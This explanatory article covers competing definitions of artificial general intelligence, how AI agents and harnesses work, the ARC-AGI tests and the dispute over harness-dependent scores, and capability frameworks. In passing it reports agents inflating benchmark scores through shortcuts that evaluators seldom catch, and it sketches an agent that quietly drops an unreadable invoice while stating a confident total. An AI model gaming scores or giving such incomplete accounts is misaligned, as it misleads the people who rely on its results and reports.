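# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and why informal demonstrations of AI agents are weak evidence for it

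## Where the term comes from and what an AI agent is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent across a wide range of tasks, usually judged against what people can do. The field has no agreed definition beyond that. Some researchers define it by the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, others by the full range of human mental abilities, and some companies by the ability to do paid work, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

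Videos and screenshots of AI agents circulate widely, and people often offer them as signs that AGI is close or already here. An agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task by operating other software, for example by searching the web or editing files. Judging these claims requires knowing what a system must be able to do to count as AGI, and how well a demonstration of an agent shows whether a system can do it.

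### Narrow and general AI

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but does nothing outside arithmetic. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is general at least in the sense that the same program can draft a letter, explain a tax rule or write computer code. Musser uses this comparison in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) to separate breadth from level of skill, describing calculators as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general though "barely articulate". Much of the dispute over AGI is about whether that kind of breadth deserves the name.

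The older term, artificial intelligence, covers both. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists chess programs, protein-structure prediction, machine translation and language models among the things it now covers. Bender, a critic of the industry, regards the term as marketing from the start. The field's founders wanted machines with something like the capacity of the human mind. An early attempt, the General Problem Solver, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing from them. According to Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the theory of AGI, such failures made most researchers wary of ambitious projects and turned them toward specific problems.

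### How the term spread

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. Gubrud argued that self-copying machines and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity. They must also be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and people must be able to use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

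Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious or have any competence their job does not require. He was concerned with whether they could replace people. On his account, people limit how fast a country can arm because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, and a system that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle would remove that limit. Some later writers have dropped the military setting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more academic than it was.

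The phrase did not spread from there. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond, and could not settle on a title. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel recalled in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that he thought it too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he rejected that term partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is a needlessly rude name for something like the chess computer Deep Blue. He also notes that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

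So Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Burnell, Legg and colleagues date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". The phrase became the title of the book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006). Goertzel had reservations about the term, including that no real intelligence is ever totally general, but he came to like it "well enough".

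In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel describe the goal as a program that can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains" and that "controls itself autonomously", with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. Gubrud had said that AGI need not be conscious and had not required it to direct itself, so the two earliest definitions disagree about whether AGI must be autonomous.

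For some years, only a small group of researchers used the term. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated their work like an attempt at a perpetual motion machine, and Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building thinking machines was seen as "a nutcase". Wang and Goertzel describe "a small but nontrivial set of researchers" outside the mainstream, with their own conferences and publications. They acknowledge that the group had no consensus on exactly what it was trying to build, but its members shared the view that intelligence is one problem and that combining specialised programs will not solve it.

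Legg pursued this ambition in business, founding DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, as Hassabis recalls in a post for the company. A magazine article reprinted by SPE, a petroleum engineers' society, describes Hassabis on a stage in San Francisco that August, hesitating before saying that he meant to build "AGI". AI companies later used the term more openly. OpenAI's launch statement of December 2015, which the AI Now Institute quotes in *The AGI Mythology*, referred to "human-level AI", but the company's 2018 charter used "AGI" and defined it by economically valuable work. *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that have said they intend to build it.

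The term stayed vague as its use spread. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the vagueness is convenient, and that definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. That may well be true of some companies, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since researchers could not agree on a definition even when there was little money in the subject. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Huang did not specify a definition or a test.

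### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, how likely it is to come next. To produce a reply, software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and, as Musser notes, considerable knowledge of the world. For example, nobody can reliably continue a paragraph about kidney disease without knowing something about kidneys.

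The software usually picks its output with some randomness, so the same request can get different replies. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated attempts at one task can produce "wildly different results", especially for tasks with many steps.

A language model on its own only produces output, and cannot open a file or send an email. Developers make an agent by connecting the model to software that can. The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, found that computer scientists have used the word in incompatible ways since the 1970s, and that leading companies still do. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". If a program's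 author fixes every step in advance and a model fills in the text at each one, the program could count as an agent under OpenAI's description but hardly under Anthropic's, because the model directs none of the steps.

Most current products fit a plainer description: an agent is an AI model run in a loop that chooses actions, carries them out with tools, reads the results and continues. Auto-GPT, an open-source program of 2023, made the design famous. It has four parts:

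- The model produces the text, including the choice of what to do next.
- Tools are functions that the model's output can set off, such as a web search, a calculator or a command that opens a file. A tool call is a piece of output that names a tool and supplies its arguments, meaning the details it needs in order to run.
- Memory is whatever carries over from one step to the next. Mostly this is the growing text of the task so far, which the model receives afresh each time. Many agents also save notes to files for later sessions.
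- The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions, tools and memory, and it runs the loop.

Suppose someone keeps twelve invoices in a folder and asks an agent how much they still owe. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the request into one text, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a tool call to list the files in the folder "invoices". This call is only a line of text in an agreed format, so the harness has to recognise it and run the command. The harness then adds the twelve file names to the text and passes it all back to the model. The model outputs calls to open the files, and the harness opens them and adds their contents. The model then outputs a call to a calculator with the unpaid amounts, and the harness runs it and adds the total. Finally, the model outputs an ordinary sentence,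 "You owe £4,310 on five invoices." Because the sentence contains no tool call, the harness stops the loop and shows it to the user.

If one of the twelve invoices is a scanned photograph, the tool for opening files may return a blank page. The model may then call another tool that reads images and get the right total, or it may leave that invoice out and add up the other eleven. Either way, the user gets one confident sentence giving a total. Someone would have to read the log, if the harness keeps one, to find out which happened.

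Much of an agent's success therefore depends on parts other than the model. The clearest example is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that a system has to figure out without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a setup that kept its reasoning state from one request to the next. Quoting either figure as simply "Astra's score" leaves out the setup, which made a difference of about 37 percentage points.

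Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its harness and built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. That seems right for predicting what a product will do, but it makes it harder to tell which part is responsible when an agent succeeds.

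### Benchmarks and informal demonstrations

Researchers usually compare systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Lassiter and Bent describe MultiCAT-Bench, a benchmark for tool use. A response counts as correct if the task needed no tool and the model called none, or if the task needed tools and every tool and argument matched the reference answer. Accuracy is the number of correct responses divided by the number of tasks.

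A score of this kind is easy to compute, but people can read too much into it. A model that called the right tools with the right arguments on every task would score 100%, and might still misreport the total of the invoices at the end. That doesn't matter if the score is used only to assess tool calls, but it does if someone cites it as evidence that the model can keep accounts. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For AGI, that property is general intelligence, or something close to it, which is much harder to define than accounting.

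A benchmark can also lack validity in less obvious ways. Burnell and colleagues point to contamination, where a high score may reflect recall because the test questions and their solutions were in the training data. Lassiter and Bent, citing work by Kapoor and colleagues on a public leaderboard for agents, note that agents often raise their scores through shortcuts that evaluators seldom catch. Still, critics of a published benchmark can read the tasks, dispute the scoring rule and run the test again.

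An informal demonstration gives them much less. The term covers any video, screenshot, post or live showing of a system at work that comes without a stated sampling rule, a count of failures or a full record. A sampling rule says how the presenter chose the run on display: the first attempt, a random one, or the best of fifty. A full record logs every tool call and result, and any help from a person. Even people who operate agents can misjudge what is happening. In a study by Shome and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent describe, some participants did not understand when they were supposed to take over from the agent. Someone looking at a screenshot of the invoice total has less information than those participants had, and cannot tell whether the total came from the first attempt or the ninth, or whether it includes the scanned invoice.

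## Definitions based on the ability to learn new tasks

Some researchers define general intelligence by how well a system copes with tasks that are new to it. An agent that totals invoices correctly may have worked out from the files what the job required, which would show this ability, or it may have met thousands of similar folders in training. Two of these definitions, one from 2007 and one from 2019, are exact enough to write as formulas. The 2019 definition came with a test, and in 2026 AI systems reached almost perfect scores on the test's newest version.

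### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence", developed the earlier definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person. An environment is anything the agent might have to handle, such as a game or a job.

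At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who notices and changes the guess will earn more, so the total reward partly reflects learning.

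The formula adds up an agent's results over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The definition admits only environments where this total cannot exceed 1.
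- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ_μ means adding the weighted results for all the environments, of which there are infinitely many. A computer must be able to calculate each one's probabilities.
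- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, because the sum could then be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests also rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

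Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. Let their complexities be 3, 4 and 10 bits (real figures would be much larger), so their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1024. With invented rewards for three agents, the weighted sums are as follows.

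| Agent | One button pays (1/8) | Alternating pays (1/16) | Chess (1/1024) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Learner that remembers one step | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Learner that remembers two steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.169 |

Legg and Hutter rank real and imagined agents in the same order. Deep Blue ranks below a crude program that keeps statistics on which action brought reward after each observation, because the crude program can learn regularities in many environments and Deep Blue plays only chess. A version of the program with a longer memory ranks higher still because it can learn to alternate between actions.

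In the toy case, if the best learner could also play perfect chess, its score would rise only from 0.169 to 0.170. Mastering one complicated task hardly raises the score, yet most of what people want from AGI is complicated. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. Their doubt is awkward for the definition if AGI means something comparable to a person.

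A more familiar objection is that nobody can calculate Υ, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, although no one could check a sequence for every pattern. Researchers could still estimate Υ by running an agent in a large sample of environments. That is a fair reply, but the definition doesn't specify what value of Υ would count as AGI, so researchers couldn't use even a good estimate to decide whether a system qualifies.

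The dependence on a reference machine seems more damaging. The reference machine is the computer, or in effect the programming language, in which the shortest programs are written, and choosing a different one changes their lengths. The change is never larger than the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but a change of ten bits is enough to alter a weight about a thousandfold. If a language had a built-in command for chess, the complexity of chess in the toy case might fall from ten bits to two, and the chess program would then score 0.25, higher than both learners. Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of machine can change rankings. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines, but acknowledge that they have no elegant solution.

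*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations may well be a good habit for an agent, but that doesn't mean simple environments should dominate its score.

Another complaint, only partly right, is that the formula ignores the resources that learning takes. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the amount of computation, and would accept a machine that got its results from an enormous table of ready-made answers, provided it did well everywhere. Speed of learning does affect the score, because an agent misses rewards while it is finding out what to do. But the formula doesn't account for what happened before the first turn, so an agent whose developers have already given it the answers gets the same credit as one that works them out.

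### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, puts that earlier preparation at the centre. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are whatever the system knows at the start. Leaving out some averaging, the score for a single task is

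skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains, from 0 to 1. Experience is the new and relevant information the system receives while learning, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty, also from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that comes from neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that solves the practice examples. The full formula combines these quantities for each task and averages the results over a chosen set of tasks, giving more weight to the valuable ones.

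For example, two systems might both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other 0.5, their scores are 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent on this task, but someone who saw only the finished performance couldn't tell.

The exact version measures all these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so, like universal intelligence, it cannot be computed. The bigger difference between the two definitions is their choice of tasks. Chollet thinks that human intelligence is quite specialised. For instance, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. He therefore wants to compare general AI with people on tasks that people can learn, rather than in every possible environment.

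A chess engine is an example of what the definition is meant to exclude. In the 1970s many researchers believed that chess required the whole range of rational thought, and people do use much of that range to play it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other tasks. The engineers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead used their own intelligence to program the method of play directly. In Chollet's terms, the priors contain almost the whole solution and leave almost nothing to generalise, so the machine's score is close to zero however well it plays.

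This objection can also apply to an engine that learns from data. Suppose an engine stores a good move for each of millions of positions and, in a new position, plays the move stored for the most similar one. It plays better with more games, and with enough of them it could beat anybody, but its method for dealing with unfamiliar positions never improves. Chollet uses a look-up table of this kind to argue that developers can "buy" any level of skill with unlimited data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had 45,000 years' worth of practice and beat top players, yet within days of its public release ordinary players had found reliable ways to defeat it. Legg and Hutter suggest changing the rules of chess as a quick check. Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

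Skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training is still useful, and someone who just wants a chess opponent should judge a chess engine by how well it plays. Chollet's definition is hard to apply to language models, because their training text covers an enormous range of subjects and no one can measure how much of the solution to a given task a model already contained. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, but a language model's priors are very different from a person's.

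### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's practical solution was a set of tasks that nobody could practise in advance. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private. The test-taker sees about three examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and draws the "after" grid for a new case, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, a diagonal line rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that psychologists think people are born with or develop very early, such as what an object is, how to count to about ten, and simple geometry.

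For years, language models could solve almost none of the ARC puzzles. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allow.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, stayed difficult for AI systems for about a year. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% at the end of 2025, at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. The winner of its public competition that year scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

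It is less certain how well these scores measure learning. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the question of whether a system that draws the right grid has acquired a rule it could reuse on closely related puzzles. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that the running costs of systems with similar accuracy differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and presents this difference in efficiency as support for Chollet's view of intelligence. But Chollet's formula leaves out running costs, and a system can be cheap to run because its developers paid for its experience earlier, during training.

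ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games require four things of an agent:

- exploration, because it learns nothing unless it acts
- modelling, which means turning what it sees into rules that predict what will happen next
- setting a goal, with very little feedback on whether it has picked the right one
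- planning a way to that goal, and changing the plan when something unexpected happens

An agent might press each key to see what moves, guess that a coloured square is an exit, and work out how to reach it. The official games are hidden, so an agent cannot have memorised them. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so an agent that tries everything until something works will do badly. This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests, since each action in a game is a piece of experience.

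R&D World reported that no leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 later scored 7.8%.

### One model, two scores

The 7.8% score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved an old mathematics problem and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

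OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised long histories that the official harness would have cut. On the public practice games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance. The company had an interest in this result, but anyone can repeat it because the games and settings are public. Chollet accepted the point, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to all users, so long as testers report the settings and the cost.

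The same two settings explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra's September scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize used the standard harness for the lower score, which passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep. The higher score came from an adapter with both settings on. That run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article for The Next Web, argues that the adapter supplied an ability the model lacked, rather than letting it use one that the standard harness had blocked. The best evidence for this reading is a run with the adapter in which the testers set Astra's reasoning effort to "none". Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Keeping a record of the game apparently improved the score more than reasoning hard about each move.

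On the other hand, the adapter contains nothing about the games and only gives the model back what the model has already worked out. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them, and none of that came from the adapter. Constantin notes that where both setups solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), as one would expect if the standard harness had been making the model repeat work.

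The second reading seems closer to the truth. GPT-5.6 had much the same help in July and reached only 38.3%, on a different set of games, so a better memory alone cannot explain Astra's result. But "hiding" isn't quite the right word, because nobody can learn a game without retaining what they find out. Chollet's definition also applies to the whole system, including its memory, so a score for the model alone may not mean much here.

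Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6's 7.8%, though widely compared, are not comparable because the first came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for Astra, which The Next Web still calls an enormous jump.

ARC Prize's December 4 results show the same gap in newer models. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

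| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | December | 81.2% | – |

Anthropic's model scores highest with the standard harness, but OpenAI's has the highest score overall, so which model is best depends on the harness.

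The public competitions went further, because entrants could design a harness for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built around an openly available model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without any training on the test games, which Frieder credits to many small choices in design and training rather than a single decisive one. Here the harness does supply part of the ability, because its designer worked out a good way to learn such games and built it in. Faisal reports that the final winner of that competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year.

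### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It designs its tests to find the "residual gap", its term for things that people learn easily and AI systems do not. A low score reveals a gap, but a perfect score shows only that this gap has closed, and others may remain. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, made this point in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* while the test was still unsolved, so the foundation did not invent it later to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. The Next Web reported that when others were calling Astra AGI in September, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

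The foundation's specific reason, as R&D World summarises it, is that the games are bounded and deterministic. Each game has a limited set of possibilities, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most human skills have to work in more open-ended and less predictable conditions. A new employee in an accounts office, for example, has to deal with unwritten rules and customers who change their minds, and may never find out whether a decision was right.

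A second reason follows from Chollet's own argument about chess. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, predicted that companies would saturate the test by training models on large collections of similar games, which would defeat its purpose. Keeping the test games hidden prevents models from memorising them, but companies can still train models on similar ones. The score counts a system's actions inside the game but not its earlier training, so a system could reach 99.9% by learning quickly or by having practised extensively beforehand. It is speculation that Astra was prepared this way, and the test cannot show whether it was.

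No one has established how well ARC scores predict success at other tasks. Chollet listed this among the weaknesses of the first version, and warned that his hopes for it might prove as mistaken as earlier hopes for chess. One encouraging sign is the foundation's December announcement, which, according to Faisal, linked the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning and exploration. But a formal proof is also a bounded task, with fixed rules and a clear end. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

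## Definitions based on the range of human abilities

Some researchers define AGI by the whole range of human mental abilities, because a system that learns unfamiliar games quickly might still be unable to recognise an angry voice or remember a name from yesterday. This definition requires a list of abilities, a human standard to compare against, and a way to combine the results. These choices can greatly change a system's overall score. For example, one kind of average can give 90% and another zero for the same ten results.

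### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, propose the Levels of AGI (2023). The scheme separately rates a system's performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, which is the range of tasks it does to a given standard. The researchers placed the systems of their time roughly as follows.

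| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
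| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of adults who have the skill in question. Its written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level in the general column, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, and may do better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. That made ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI", a lower level than the name suggests. They considered Competent the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

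The scheme considers what a system can do, not how it does it, mostly for practical reasons. Scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a definition that required consciousness. Abilities are easier to test; a bilingual reader can check a translation, for example. Chollet would object that skill may come from training data rather than intelligence. The scheme partly answers this by including the ability to learn new skills among the required tasks, on the grounds that no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. It does not require physical tasks, and it rates autonomy on a separate scale.

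It also rates a system's potential rather than its results in everyday use. The image generator DALL-E 2 counted as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, although it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers. Many users got only Competent results because they struggled to write good instructions.

A bigger difficulty is that Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or define "most". Suppose a test had 100 tasks, and a system reached the 95th percentile on 60 of them and the 10th percentile on the other 40. This system would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging, two levels lower, if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. They leave the exact figure as an open research question.

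They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system also passed the new tasks, any remaining failures would probably be too unusual to matter. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because testers only have to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

Lassiter and Bent also report a criticism from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), that Morris and colleagues' scheme has several grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. The paper proposes five levels of generality instead, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The criticism is fair, though Morris and colleagues do define generality as a range, which allows for degrees. More grades would describe the system with 60 good results better than "general" does. But the grade would still depend on how the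 tester divided up the tasks, such as whether writing counted as one task or twelve.

### DeepMind's list of mental faculties

In March 2026 DeepMind researchers proposed a list of what to test. Burnell and colleagues, a group that includes Legg and Morris, divide human cognition into eight basic faculties:

- perception, which includes taking in images, sounds and text
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions
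- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and knowing its limits
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

They add two composite faculties that draw on several of the others, problem solving and social cognition.

Their test procedure has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, be kept private so that the system cannot have seen them in training, and be checked by an independent party. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles,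 with an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

The rule about tools exists because a tool can change what a test measures. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. It would be unfair to compare that system with a person who has no search engine.

Burnell and colleagues set no threshold for AGI. They expect a system that falls below the human median on even one of the ten faculties to struggle with some real-world tasks, and one above the median on all ten to do well in many situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need more scrutiny, because no practical sample of people covers the full range of human ability.

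The new framework compares systems with the median person, while Levels of AGI compares them with skilled adults. Medical knowledge, for example, falls under memory in the new framework. Most adults know little medicine, so a system could know more than the median person and still know far less than an average doctor.

This is still only a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are for imaginary systems. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and acknowledge that researchers still have to show how strongly each faculty affects performance in real work.

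### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already published scores for real systems in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. By their definition, an AGI must have at least the breadth and depth of mental ability of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory.

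Hendrycks and colleagues turned the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0% | 7% |
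| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

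The percentages are less exact than they look, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but provide no fixed set of questions. They accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with people. The standard is also higher than its name suggests. A score of 100% represents mastery of every domain rather than a college degree, so a graduate who had forgotten calculus would score lower.

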